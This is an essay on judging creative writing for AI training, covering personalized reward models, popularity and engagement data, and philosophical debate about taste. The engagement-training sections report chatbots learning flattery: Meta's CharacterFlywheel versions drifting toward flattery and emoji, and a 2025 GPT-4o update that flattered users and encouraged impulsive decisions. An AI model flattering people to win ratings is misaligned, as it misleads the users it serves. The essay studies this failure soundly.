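| Story | First half's score | Second half's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Lyrical | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Comic | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |

A single reward fitted to the averages ranks the plain story first, although every reader prefers one of the other two. Its lead is only half a point, but preference optimization can amplify it. If the model initially wrote all three stories equally often, the exact solution with β = 0.1 would make the plain story e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as either of the others, and the model would write it 99% of the time.

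Forced choices between the same stories give a different result. Readers split evenly on every pair, so a Bradley–Terry reward model rates all three stories equally. If the lyrical group grows to 60% of readers, the lyrical story wins by either method, and the other 40% get a story they score at 2.

A magazine that has to print one story for everyone can reasonably choose the plain one, since no reader hates it. A chatbot writes a new story for each person, so it doesn't need to compromise. Giving each half of the readers their favorite would raise the average score from 6 to 9.

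Developers could do this only if they knew who made each choice. According to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), they usually merge annotators' choices by majority vote or a similar method before training the reward model, which discards that information.

### Modeling one reader

A personalized reward model predicts the judgments of one person or group. One common design gives each user a list of numbers, called a preference vector. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) uses a formula of this kind:

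reward for user i = θᵢ₁φ₁ + θᵢ₂φ₂ + … + θᵢdφd

The φs describe the text, and the θs measure how much user i likes each feature. Suppose φ₁ is 1 for a lyrical story, φ₂ is 1 for a comic one, and both are 0 for a plain one. Readers in the first half of the example have the vector (3, −4), so for them the lyrical story's reward is 3 higher than the plain story's and the comic story's is 4 lower. Readers in the second half have (−4, 3). Averaging the vectors gives (−0.5, −0.5), which ranks the plain story first even though none of the readers do.

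By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reader with the vector (3, −4) would choose the lyrical story over the plain one 95% of the time.

Real systems have many features but few choices from each person. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reduces the problem by learning a small set of reward functions from many users. It treats a new user's reward as a weighted mixture of these functions, so only the weights have to be estimated from that user's choices. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses weighted mixtures for images, combining existing scores for appearance and match to the prompt. In its tests, the fitted mixtures described people's preferences better than the best single score did.

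A system can also model a new user's taste by comparing them with earlier users. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), which concerns screen designs, selects a few comparisons for the new user and uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to past users who would have answered similarly. Suppose half of past users prefer lyrical stories and half prefer comic ones, and each group picks its favorite kind 90% of the time. After a new user picks one lyrical story over a comic one, the lyrical group gets 90% of the weight. After a second such pick, it gets about 99%.

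Other systems describe a person's taste in words. *PreferThinker* (2025) writes a profile of someone's visual likes and dislikes from reference images and uses it to judge new images. The model in Lee, Park and Kim's *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) generates reasons for a user's past choices and derives criteria from them, with no extra training for each user. An advantage of a written profile is that the person it describes could read and correct it.

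Whichever design they use, developers can avoid retraining the writing model for every reader by having it write several drafts and using the personal reward to choose one. But if post-training has narrowed the model's writing so much that every draft is a lighthouse story, even a perfect model of the reader's taste can't select a story about anything else.

### Results for text

Very few past choices from a user seem to be enough to improve a reward model somewhat on chatbot answers. *P-GenRM* (2026) tested a generative reward model with different numbers of past choices per user.

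| Past choices per user | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

The plateau after three choices doesn't show that three can capture a person's taste, because three binary choices have only eight possible patterns and can at best place a user in a broad group. The answers also weren't fiction, and the same model reached only 65.3% with three choices on another dataset.

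In Chung and colleagues' study of creative writing, models trained on 90 of one reader's choices reached 75.8% accuracy, and those trained on only 15 reached around 70%. A model trained on the pooled majority votes reached 67.7%. However, the testing method strongly favored the personal models. The researchers tested each model after each of ten passes through the training data and kept its best result. Chance can inflate that result more for a personal model, which was tested on only 10 pairs, than for the pooled model, which was tested on 200.

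Picking the best of several results inflates accuracy much more on a small test. If a model guessed at random and its ten results were independent, its best score would average 74% on 10 pairs but 55% on 200. Successive versions of a model resemble each other, so the real inflation must be smaller, but it could still account for the whole gap.

Simpler models in the same study avoid this problem. A logistic regression fitted to one reader's choices reached about 62%. A language model that read 90 choices and wrote a profile of the reader reached 61%, and giving it more choices made little difference. But a model shared by all readers, adjusted using their survey answers about reading habits and tastes, also reached 62%. That model did use test results to decide when to stop training, though on far more pairs.

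A better test is whether a personal model clearly beats the best accuracy possible for a model that gives every reader the same answer. With a kappa of 0.14 for agreement between readers, the formula for the ceiling on held-out accuracy puts that limit at about 69%. A personal model that clearly beat 69% on untouched test pairs would have to capture something about individual taste. The 75.8% result would pass if it were reliable, but the 62% result does not.

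The researchers in this study described each reader's choices with 13 features, such as suspense and dialogue, and found that most readers had only mild preferences. One reader liked dialogue so much that the analysis put that person in a separate group. Personalization may help a few readers like this one a lot but make little difference for most.

### Results for images

The evidence is better for images, because researchers have collected more judgments per person. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) had about 200 people rate some 5,000 AI images. Fifteen people rated each image, and each person rated 365 images on average. Their predictor learns a vector for each rater. For a new user, it blends the vectors of the five raters whose ratings suggest the most similar taste.

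Users disagreed about which image they preferred in some of the test pairs. A reward model that gives everyone the same answer can do no better than chance on these pairs. The personalized predictor was right 61.4% of the time for known users and 55.2% for new ones, so it had learned something about individual taste, but not much about new users' tastes.

On all pairs, it predicted new users' preferences with 66.3% accuracy when given 15 ratings from each user, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3. Accuracy was 63.7% with 5 ratings and 65.1% with 25. More information about a person shouldn't make predictions worse, so differences of this size may be noise, and the 66.3% figure comes from the setting that did best on the test set.

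Averaged over three datasets, removing the user vectors altogether lowered accuracy for known users from 73.1% to 71.2% but raised it for new users from 70.6% to 71.9%, which casts more doubt on the blending. One possible reason is how the system finds similar users. It averages the embeddings of the images a person has rated, giving higher-rated images more weight. Even a disliked image pulls the average towards itself, though less strongly, so with 15 images the result may depend largely on which ones the person happened to see.

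Maerten and colleagues also used the predictor to steer an image generator. A language model wrote 20 versions of a prompt, the generator drew them, and the best-scoring version started the next round. In a blind study of six known users, images tuned to a person's own taste scored 1065 on a chess-style rating scale. Images tuned to someone else's taste scored 1038, the originals 1016 and images tuned with HPSv3 959. These ratings imply that people preferred an image made for them to the original 57% of the time, and to one made for another user 54% of the time. Much of the improvement over HPSv3 came from a better general predictor, and tuning to personal taste added a little more.

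### Objections to personalization

A system rewarded for pleasing one reader could learn to flatter her, for example by giving every hero her profession and opinions. A pooled reward can also encourage flattery, but not flattery tailored to a particular reader. Developers can reduce the risk by estimating her taste from stories that weren't written for her, such as published fiction. This protection weakens if the system keeps learning from her reactions to its own stories, because her enjoyment of a flattering story then counts as evidence of her taste.

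Personalization could also narrow what each person reads, even as it makes stories more varied across readers. As with the horizon endings, a mild preference can become dominant. If a reader chooses lyrical stories over comic ones 60% of the time, the exact solution with β = 0.1 would make 98% of her stories lyrical. A developer could counter this by scoring a month's stories together, so that a tenth lyrical story in a row adds less to the score than the first.

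A record of someone's choices can be sensitive, especially if it shows an interest in stories about illness, sex or politics. Some systems also collect personal details. Maerten and colleagues' predictor uses details such as age, gender and nationality, but omitting them lowered its accuracy for new users by only 0.3 percentage points. Using these details may also lead a model to treat someone as a typical member of an age group. The choices are harder to omit, but a preference vector is a short list of numbers, so a developer could keep it on the reader's own device. A company that generates the stories on its servers would still see what the reader asks for.

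The hardest problem is that tastes change, partly through reading. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* assumes that each user has one fixed vector, and Hönekopp's repeat ratings were only a week apart. Stability over a week is weak evidence of what a reader will like in five years. Smithsonian Magazine's *What's Beautiful?* describes a survey of thousands of volunteers which suggests that life experience shapes much of what individuals find attractive in a face. If the same is true of prose, a system that chooses someone's stories also shapes the taste it is meant to predict.

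Giving recent choices more weight lets a model follow a change in a reader's taste that has already happened. It doesn't help a reader who would come to love difficult prose after three difficult books, because her record predicts that she will dislike the first. A system could occasionally offer her stories outside her profile and ask for her opinion again after she has read more of that kind. She will score some of them low at first, so a developer who wants to leave room for her taste to develop has to accept a lower predicted reward. How much lower a reward to accept depends on whether some tastes are better than others, which the developer can't determine from her choices alone.

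## Popularity, sales and engagement as measures of quality

Websites record what millions of people buy, upvote, finish reading or reply to, without paying anyone to judge. Developers can't simply use these records instead of judges, because people choose only from the stories they come across. Whether they come across a story depends on where a site lists it, what it costs, when it appeared, how popular its genre is and how many readers it already has.

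Suppose a site shows story A to 10,000 people and story B to 500, and 300 people finish A while 25 finish B. A looks twelve times as popular, but only 3% of the people who saw it finished it, compared with 5% for B.

### The same songs in nine markets

A real hit happens once, so nobody can check whether it would have succeeded with different early buyers. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) addressed this problem with Music Lab, a website that ran several markets side by side. Its 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. An independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else entered one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each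 song. Every song started with zero downloads.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first version showed the songs in a grid, in random order. The second showed them in a single column, with the most downloaded songs first in the eight worlds. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reports the inequality and unpredictability of the results. Inequality is a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs get equal shares of the downloads and close to 1 when one song gets them all. Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds, or between two random halves of the independent group.

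| Layout | Download counts | Inequality | Unpredictability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Hidden | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Grid | Visible | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Column | Hidden | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Column, most popular first | Visible | 0.51 | 1.3 |

An average song gets 1/48 of the downloads, or 2.1%, so a typical difference of 1.3 points between worlds is large.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group, where the mostly teenage visitors chose on their own. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The experiment can't show whether a critic would have admired the same songs.

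Krumme and colleagues split each download into two steps, trying a song and then keeping it. In their model, the download counts affect only the first step:

chance of trying a song ∝ position × (α × appeal + downloads so far)

A song's appeal is its share of listens when no counts are visible, which depends on how attractive its name is. In the column version, α = 200 fit best. An average song then starts with a weight of 200/48, or about 4.2, so about four early downloads double its chance of attracting another listener, even before it moves up the list. In the grid, where α was 900, doubling that chance takes about 19 downloads.

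The model gives each song a fixed chance of being downloaded by those who listen to it, taken from the independent group, and still roughly reproduces the inequality and unpredictability in the worlds with visible counts. This suggests that the counts did not change what people thought of a song after hearing it, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers chose α to fit those same results. They also found that a song's appeal had almost no relation to how often its listeners downloaded it. The original measure of quality therefore combines how good a song is with how catchy its name is. The share of listeners who download a song is a cleaner measure, and the equivalent for a novel would be the share of its readers who finish it.

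*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) showed that false popularity can become real. Salganik and Watts inverted the counts so that unpopular songs looked popular. Among 12,207 participants, most songs went on to gain the popularity they had falsely been given, though the very best songs eventually recovered. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009) used Music Lab data to show that early counts can also be enough to forecast the winners, so a model could predict hits without learning anything about music.

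Later experiments suggest that a song's position on the page may matter more than the download count beside it. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), which repeated the Music Lab design with images, describes one study in which position had twice the effect of social influence. It also mentions a supervised laboratory version that found no effect of social influence.

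Visible popularity changes what people make as well as what they choose. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), 1,008 people edited 256-pixel black-and-white images in 128 separate chains. Each participant saw up to 12 recent images, picked one and changed up to 24 pixels, hoping that later participants would pick the result. In half the chains, participants could also see how often others had picked each image.

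Those chains had less variety. People in them had 16% lower odds of turning an image into something fundamentally different and 18% higher odds of extending an existing pattern. For the first 48 of 60 rounds, other people rated their images as less creative and less beautiful. The gap then shrank and may have reversed, perhaps because cautious edits do less damage once an image is good.

### Ratings after a prize

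Exposure changes who reads and rates a book, though star ratings seem less dependent on exposure than sales, because a book with few readers can still have a high average. Balázs Kovács and Amanda Sharkey compared thousands of Goodreads reviews of 64 books that won or were shortlisted for major prizes between 2007 and 2011, according to an abstract on Social Science Space (2014). *Books rate more negatively after winning award, study finds* (2014) explains that the books formed 32 pairs, each with one winner. Readers judged the winners more harshly after the prize announcement.

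The ratings that the researchers predicted for winning and losing books were equivalent before the prize announcement, but lower for the winners afterwards. Sharkey, quoted by Science 2.0, takes this as direct evidence that prizes attract people who wouldn't normally like that kind of book. According to Chicago Booth, the negative effect of winning disappeared when the researchers accounted for the change in readers' tastes and the book's greater popularity.

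An average rating therefore measures how well a book suits the people currently reading it. If a website promotes a story because the story's fans love it, the rating may fall as the story reaches readers it suits less well.

### How AI-written books sell

People pay for AI-written novels, often without knowing that a model was involved. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the AI detector Pangram on the full text of 14,419 genre-fiction books, nearly all self-published, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text. The researchers then compared how the books sold, from pre-orders through the first 90 days after release.

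| Share of text flagged as AI | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

These figures imply that a book in the bottom row sold, on average, about 53% as many copies as one with no flagged text. Some sold many more, and the highest earner sold 80,431 copies for $643,000. The study left out books with almost no sales, so the gap would be wider if AI-heavy books are more likely to be among them.

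The gap between AI-containing books and other books is weak evidence about the prose, because different people publish the two kinds. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) also found that readers use AI-containing books less, but attributes most of the difference to which authors use AI. An established novelist may have a following, an editor and a better cover as well as more skill. To isolate the effect of AI text, researchers would have to compare books by the same author or hold these advantages constant in some other way.

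Reimers and Waldfogel measure usage by counting the ratings each book receives, adjusted for how long it has been on sale. The paper's January version, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, called this measure quality, and the later title replaces "Quality" with "Usage". The estimated benefit to readers has also shrunk. The January version suggested that AI could raise the value readers get from the book market by a quarter to a half. In May, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by NBER, the economics institute that issued the paper, put the gain at roughly 5% to 10%, and the latest abstract calls it modest. A count of readers is hard to convert into an estimate of how much they gained, even with data on hundreds of thousands of books.

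### Style, sales and prizes

If popular books shared a style, a model could learn it from sales alone. In 2013, Ashok, Feng and Choi reported up to 84% accuracy in telling popular novels from unpopular ones by their writing style. They measured success by downloads from Project Gutenberg, where most books are old. Those downloads partly reflect which novels have lasted, but also which ones schools assign and which have been made into films.

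Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the language of recent bestsellers with that of 200 books that had won or been finalists for literary awards. They looked for expressions of at least five words that occur in no more than five books in Google's collection and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. These expressions covered 41.6% of the text in the 200 top-selling books with substantial AI text, 37.2% in the 200 top-selling books with none, and 19.1% in the award winners and finalists.

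So the two groups of bestsellers resembled each other much more than either resembled the prize books. But genre could explain much of this, because romance and thrillers reuse more familiar situations than the literary fiction that usually wins these prizes. For each tenfold increase in revenue, coverage rose by 7.6 percentage points among the AI-heavy bestsellers and by 1.1 points among the others. The 1.1-point rise could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two trends (p = 0.063).

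One of the shared expressions was "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water". If such phrases correlate with sales, a reward model trained on revenue would learn to favor them, whether they helped sell the books or were just common in genres that sell well.

### Training on votes and engagement

Upvotes and chatbot votes are closer to judgments than sales are, since a voter has usually seen the text. But they still reflect the taste of a particular crowd. LitBench's reward model, trained on Reddit votes, did not help recognize experts' edits. Length and formatting also influence votes. When LM Arena's operators estimated and corrected for these effects in 2024, several leading models moved up or down the ranking.

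Engagement data can be collected without asking users to vote. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early use at Chai, an app where people talk to invented characters. The company trained a reward model to predict whether a user would reply to a message. The chatbot, a small model fine-tuned on novels, then drafted several responses and sent the one with the highest score. In live tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%.

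In its simplest form, a label based on whether the user replies counts the chatbot's last message in every conversation as a failure. A satisfying ending to a story gives the user a good reason to stop, so rewarding replies favors cliffhangers and stories that never finish.

Meta found other problems with such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement in week-long tests, by as much as 19.4% on one measure. But the main reward came from trained annotators, who compared how engaging responses were. The team found that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model that predicts thumbs-up learns to favor flattery.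 Users also tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a helpful clarifying question before it, so the model learns to prefer long answers over clarifying questions.

The twelfth version was the exception. Meta's reward model preferred it in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, but in only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing. The new version also used far more emoji. In the live test with real users, one measure of engagement barely moved and the other fell by 2.9%, a failure that the reward model had not predicted. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning, and uses predicted replies and thumbs-up only to help select training examples, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

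At OpenAI, by contrast, a live test hid the failure. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The company believes that the new reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. A personalized story generator trained on such signals could have the same problem.

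### Readers outside the panels

Expert panels also have blind spots, and data on what many readers do can make up for some of them. Various kinds of romance make up about 60% of the self-published genre fiction that Chakrabarty and colleagues sampled. The experts in the studies of imitation and editing came mostly from creative-writing programs, whose standards may have little to do with what makes a romance work. Sales data at least include people who choose to read these books.

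Sales and reading records also cover whole books, which panels rarely have time to read. If many people stop at chapter nine, or finish the book but don't buy the sequel, the author learns something about the plot that no judge of a 450-word passage could tell them. A reader who spends ten hours on a novel also gives it far more time than a paid judge spends picking the better paragraph.

### Correcting for exposure

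A website can remove much of the effect of exposure by showing each new story to a random group of readers before its votes become visible. Groups of 1,000 can be large enough. If 45% of one group finish their story and 40% of another group finish theirs, the difference of 5 points is more than twice its standard error of 2.2 points.

The random readers should come from people who might have chosen that kind of story. If a romance went to a random sample of everyone, people it wasn't meant for would rate it lower, as happens after a book wins a prize.

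Developers who have only past records can compare stories of the same genre, price and age. LitBench's rule about posting times is a simple version of this, and Chakrabarty and colleagues use the same launch period for every book. These controls are not enough to compare books from different years. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, launch revenue per selling book fell in seven of eight genres among books with no AI text. A reward model trained on raw revenue would score the newer human-written books lower, even though part of the drop may have come from more books competing for the same readers.

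A website that has estimated quality from fair comparisons could list stories by quality instead of popularity. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) proves that, in a model of such a market, the best product almost certainly ends up with the whole market under this ranking. Success becomes predictable, and visible popularity helps the best product instead of a lucky one. But the proof assumes that quality is a single number that is the same for everyone. In the earlier example of lyrical and comic readers, the website would end up selling the same story to both groups, and a model trained on those sales would predict that nobody wants the other story.

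## Whether creative quality has a ground truth

Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether a work's quality can be the same for everyone, and their answers imply different choices of judge.

David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) starts from two common-sense views that seem to conflict. One is that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who feels it, so nobody's taste is mistaken. The other is that some works are clearly better than others. Hume thought calling the minor poet John Ogilby Milton's equal was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as a mountain.

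Hume observed that people treat tastes as equal when the works being compared seem nearly equal, but forget this principle when the works are far apart. Hönekopp's ratings of faces fit this observation well, since private taste mattered far more for middling faces than for the most and least attractive ones.

### Hume's true judges

Hume grants that beauty is a feeling and not a property of the work. But he argues that some features tend to please people because of how human minds are built, and that many readers miss them for reasons others can identify. He therefore lists five marks of a "true judge".

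| Mark | What it requires | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Delicacy | Noticing small qualities, even in a mixture | Only obvious features have any effect |
| Practice | Long experience of that kind of art | The verdict is confused and hesitant |
| Comparison | Knowing better and worse examples | Trivial merits win admiration |
| Freedom from prejudice | Taking the standpoint of the intended audience | The judge's own time, place or friendships decide |
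| Good sense | Following how the parts serve the work's purpose | Good design goes unnoticed |

The standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of such judges. Hume also wants them to read a work more than once, because a first reading is hurried. Few of the experiments on fiction have asked for a second reading. *The Algorithmic Eye*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Hume's description to language models, which have plenty of material for comparison because they have absorbed millions of examples of human writing. GPT models gave high marks to Heilig's ornate nonsense, which suggests they have less delicacy.

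Hume thought even good judges can differ without either being at fault, because of temperament, age or the customs of their country. A reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can settle which preference is right. Scholars disagree about how much Hume's "true judges" can differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, some take them to be real people with unavoidable biases, and others take them to be perfect judges who never disagree.

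If blameless differences in taste remain, the standard ranks only some pairs of works, and a single reward can't represent that. Giving Ovid and Tacitus equal rewards doesn't help, because a slightly better version of Ovid would then rank above Tacitus for everyone, while the fifty-year-old reader would still prefer Tacitus.

### The charge of circularity

Critics of Hume object that he defines good art as what good judges approve, and can identify good judges only by their approval of good art. Peter Kivy (1967), in *Hume's Standard of Taste*, replied that three of Hume's five marks of a good judge can be recognized outside criticism. People can recognize good sense and fair-mindedness in someone who has never reviewed a book, and Kivy thought that delicacy of taste usually accompanies general emotional sensitivity. On Kivy's account, practice and comparison remain circular because both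 require a judge to have studied beautiful works.

In *Not Circular*, Windsor (2023) finds the argument weakest on delicacy. Hume recommends cultivating taste as a relief for people whose emotions are too easily stirred, which suggests that they don't already have it. Practice and comparison are less of a problem for Windsor, since a judge needs to have seen many varied works, but they don't all have to be good.

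Windsor's own solution is the test of time. If people in many countries have admired a work for centuries, it counts as good before anyone has identified the true judges. Critics can draw rough rules from such works. A judge who repeatedly finds merits and faults that fit these rules and that others had missed gives evidence of delicacy.

Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine and call it good, but one also tastes leather and the other iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. For Hume, producing a rule of art is like finding the key. Christopher MacLachlan, in *Hume and the Standard of Taste*, points out that the comparison is awkward because the key proved two men right against the crowd, while Hume uses the rules to make a lone critic give way to general opinion.

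The key also shows only that the men really tasted leather, not that leather makes wine worse. A developer could build a similar test for fiction by planting a contradiction or a borrowed phrase in a story and recording which readers notice it. That test would have a ground truth only for perception. A reader who notices the borrowed phrase and likes it has made no error that the test can detect.

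Kivy also objects that saying a critic has good sense praises the critic as well as describing them, so a dispute about a poem can turn into a dispute about the critic. Windsor answers that people can check good sense and fairness against facts, but accepts that Hume still has to explain why these qualities suit a judge of art, since some dance music, for example, may be best appreciated drunk.

### Why follow ideal critics?

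Even if a developer could find perfect judges, they would face a question that Jerrold Levinson raises in *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002): why should a reader who enjoys other things care what those judges like? Riggle (2015) sets out the answer in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, starting from masterpieces that have stood the test of time. Ideal critics are people who can fully appreciate these masterpieces, and a work's value is its capacity to reward such people. Other readers can therefore use the critics' preferences to find more rewarding works. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* treats the standard as a means of prediction, which people want so that they can find the works that will please them most.

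The prediction may fail for a particular reader. Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, argues that we are unlikely to know how a perfected version of ourselves would respond, because character and life history affect what each of us appreciates. Riggle raises another concern with the example of Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart. Perfecting Oliver's taste would let him appreciate more of the world's art but might weaken his attachment to the works that matter most to him.

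Training on ideal critics' judgments therefore assumes that readers can, and want to, develop those critics' taste. That assumption is reasonable for a student who asks for help with literary fiction, but much less so for someone who wants a bedtime story tonight.

Ideal critics would also tend to agree with one another, which the philosopher Alexander Nehamas calls a nightmare. Levinson replies that such critics could still choose freely among equally great works. Riggle (2013) examines this reply in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, but doubts that the agreement would be a nightmare, because it isn't obvious what is wrong with a world where everyone sincerely loves the same things.

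A writing model would keep that freedom only where the works were exactly equal in quality. Otherwise, preference optimization could make a slightly better work much more frequent, as with the horizon endings. A ground truth would therefore not prevent homogenization, because a model trained with a perfectly accurate judge could still write nearly the same excellent story every time.

### Agreement without proof

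Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), separates the beautiful from the merely agreeable. Someone who enjoys a wine speaks only for themselves, whereas someone who calls a poem beautiful claims that everyone ought to agree, even though the judgment rests on a feeling of pleasure and no argument can prove it. Kant justifies demanding agreement by assuming a "common sense", a shared capacity for feeling, which he treats as an ideal rather than an observed fact.

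In *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*, Robson traces to Kant the view that even if a hundred people praise a work, their praise gives nobody grounds for calling it beautiful. On this view, a reward model trained on votes may predict approval very well, but its score is never a judgment of beauty.

Kant's demand also differs from a forecast because it concerns what others should like, while Leder and colleagues asked people to rate what others would like. Someone who admires a difficult novel may expect most readers to give up on it and still think those readers are missing something, but an ordinary preference pair records neither belief.

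Frank Sibley, in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), looked at more specific words, such as "graceful" and "garish". A vase may be delicate because of its pale color and thin curves, but no list of such features guarantees delicacy, since another vase with the same features may look insipid. People have to see the quality for themselves, and a critic helps by pointing to the details that produce it. Sibley later distinguished these descriptions from bare verdicts on how good a work is.

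This is a problem for rubrics that try to define quality through measurable features. Rubrics that use words like "elegant" have a different problem. Hume noticed that everyone praises elegance and condemns bombast, but critics stop agreeing when they turn to particular works, because they mean different things by those words. Two annotators can therefore both value elegance and still disagree about which story is elegant. Sibley's account supports asking judges to mark the lines that make a story graceful or garish, so that others can look at the same lines.

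### Class, and disagreement without fault

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* (1979) that taste marks social class. In surveys of 1,217 people in France in the 1960s, preferences in music and pictures varied with education and family background. Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* appealed mainly to the highly educated, and *The Blue Danube* to working-class listeners. Bourdieu held that an artwork means something only to people who know the code behind it (quoted in *Matters of Taste*, The American Scholar). Families and schools teach that code unequally, and people who know it can pass off their advantage as natural good taste.

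Learning a taste through schooling doesn't make it mistaken. People learn algebra through schooling too, and algebra is still true. But a mathematician can offer a proof to someone who went to a different school, while a critic has no proof to offer. Bourdieu's findings therefore strengthen the suspicion that experts agree mainly because they had similar schooling.

The relativist philosopher C. J. Ducasse goes further in *Tastes Cannot Be Disputed*, holding that neither consensus nor the test of time can prove a thing beautiful. More recent relativists try to explain what Max Kölbel calls "faultless disagreement", a real disagreement in which neither side has made a mistake. Suppose Ana says a story is good and Ben says it isn't. If each means only "good by my standard", neither is wrong, but they aren't contradicting each other. The relativist says both are assessing the same claim, and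 its truth depends on whose standard applies.

This resembles a personalized reward model, but it doesn't make every judgment faultless. If Ben skipped the last page, he may have misjudged the story by his own standard.

Hume and Kant both assume that ordinary people think some judgments of beauty are better than others. *De Pulchritudine Non Est Disputandum?* (Cova et al., 2019) tested this with more than 2,000 people in 19 countries and found that most did not treat their own judgments of beauty as correct for everyone. This weakens the argument from common sense for a universal standard, but the standard could still exist, since most people could be wrong about what their judgments involve. The study also doesn't show how the same people would compare Milton with Ogilby, where the gap is much wider than in many everyday disagreements.

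### Judging for yourself

*Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* (C. Thi Nguyen, 2020) argues that judgments of art can be correct or incorrect, but that the main value lies in working them out. Similarly, a player tries to win a game although the point is to play, and looking up the answer to a puzzle defeats the purpose of doing it. On this account, people can readily take a doctor's word about pills but not a critic's word that a piece of music is beautiful, even if the critic is right.

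Nguyen's example is Brandon, who goes through museums with an audio guide. He looks at every detail the guide mentions and accepts its verdict only once he can see the quality himself, but he never explores a painting without help. His opinions are reliable and he has seen the art firsthand, yet Nguyen thinks Brandon's aesthetic life is missing something important.

On this account, developers can still learn from experts, because they are collecting verdicts to train a model, not trying to appreciate the stories, and Nguyen would trust Brandon to pass on sound judgments. The argument matters more for how judges work and what the model rewards. Judges who see other people's votes or follow detailed guidelines are partly reporting someone else's conclusions. And if a story's value lies in exploring it, judges who choose quickly between two texts may penalize the one that takes longer to work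 out.

### Exposure and the test of time

The test of time depends on works lasting because they are good, but they might instead seem good because people keep seeing them. James Cutting studied this effect, known as mere exposure, in *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and Mere Exposure* (2003). As Gizmodo describes the study, students came to prefer an artist's obscure paintings over the well-known ones after seeing the obscure ones more often. If exposure works this way, paintings can stay famous because museums and publishers keep reproducing the ones people already know.

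All of those paintings were by acclaimed artists, so the study couldn't show whether people would also grow to like bad art. *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (Meskin, Phelan and colleagues, 2013) tested this with paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work many critics regard as kitsch, and the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, students liked Kinkade's paintings less after exposure and Millais's more. The paper's abstract, which Improbable Research's *"Mere Exposure to Bad Art" and The Museum of Bad Art* (2013) reprints, reports only that exposure made people like bad art less.

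The fall is hard to explain by familiarity alone. It also fits Hume's remark that some florid beauty pleases at first but "soon palls upon the taste". The two painters differ in many ways besides quality, though, and viewers might simply tire of Kinkade's style faster.

A test of artistic quality can easily become circular. In a blog post, Meskin, Moore and colleagues say that they considered using Armen Eloyan's deliberately crude paintings in follow-up experiments because they seemed suitably bad, but dropped them after growing to like them. If paintings stop counting as bad when people grow to like them, an experiment can't discover that exposure makes people like bad art. This problem doesn't affect the Kinkade result.

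Robson defends a modest version of the test of time. To pass, a work must continue to be judged favorably by suitable critics from different periods. Mere survival isn't enough. William McGonagall's verse, for example, has stayed in print for over a century because it is so entertainingly bad. Failing the test doesn't prove a work is bad, since works get lost, and critics have undervalued many good ones because of the artist's sex, race or class.

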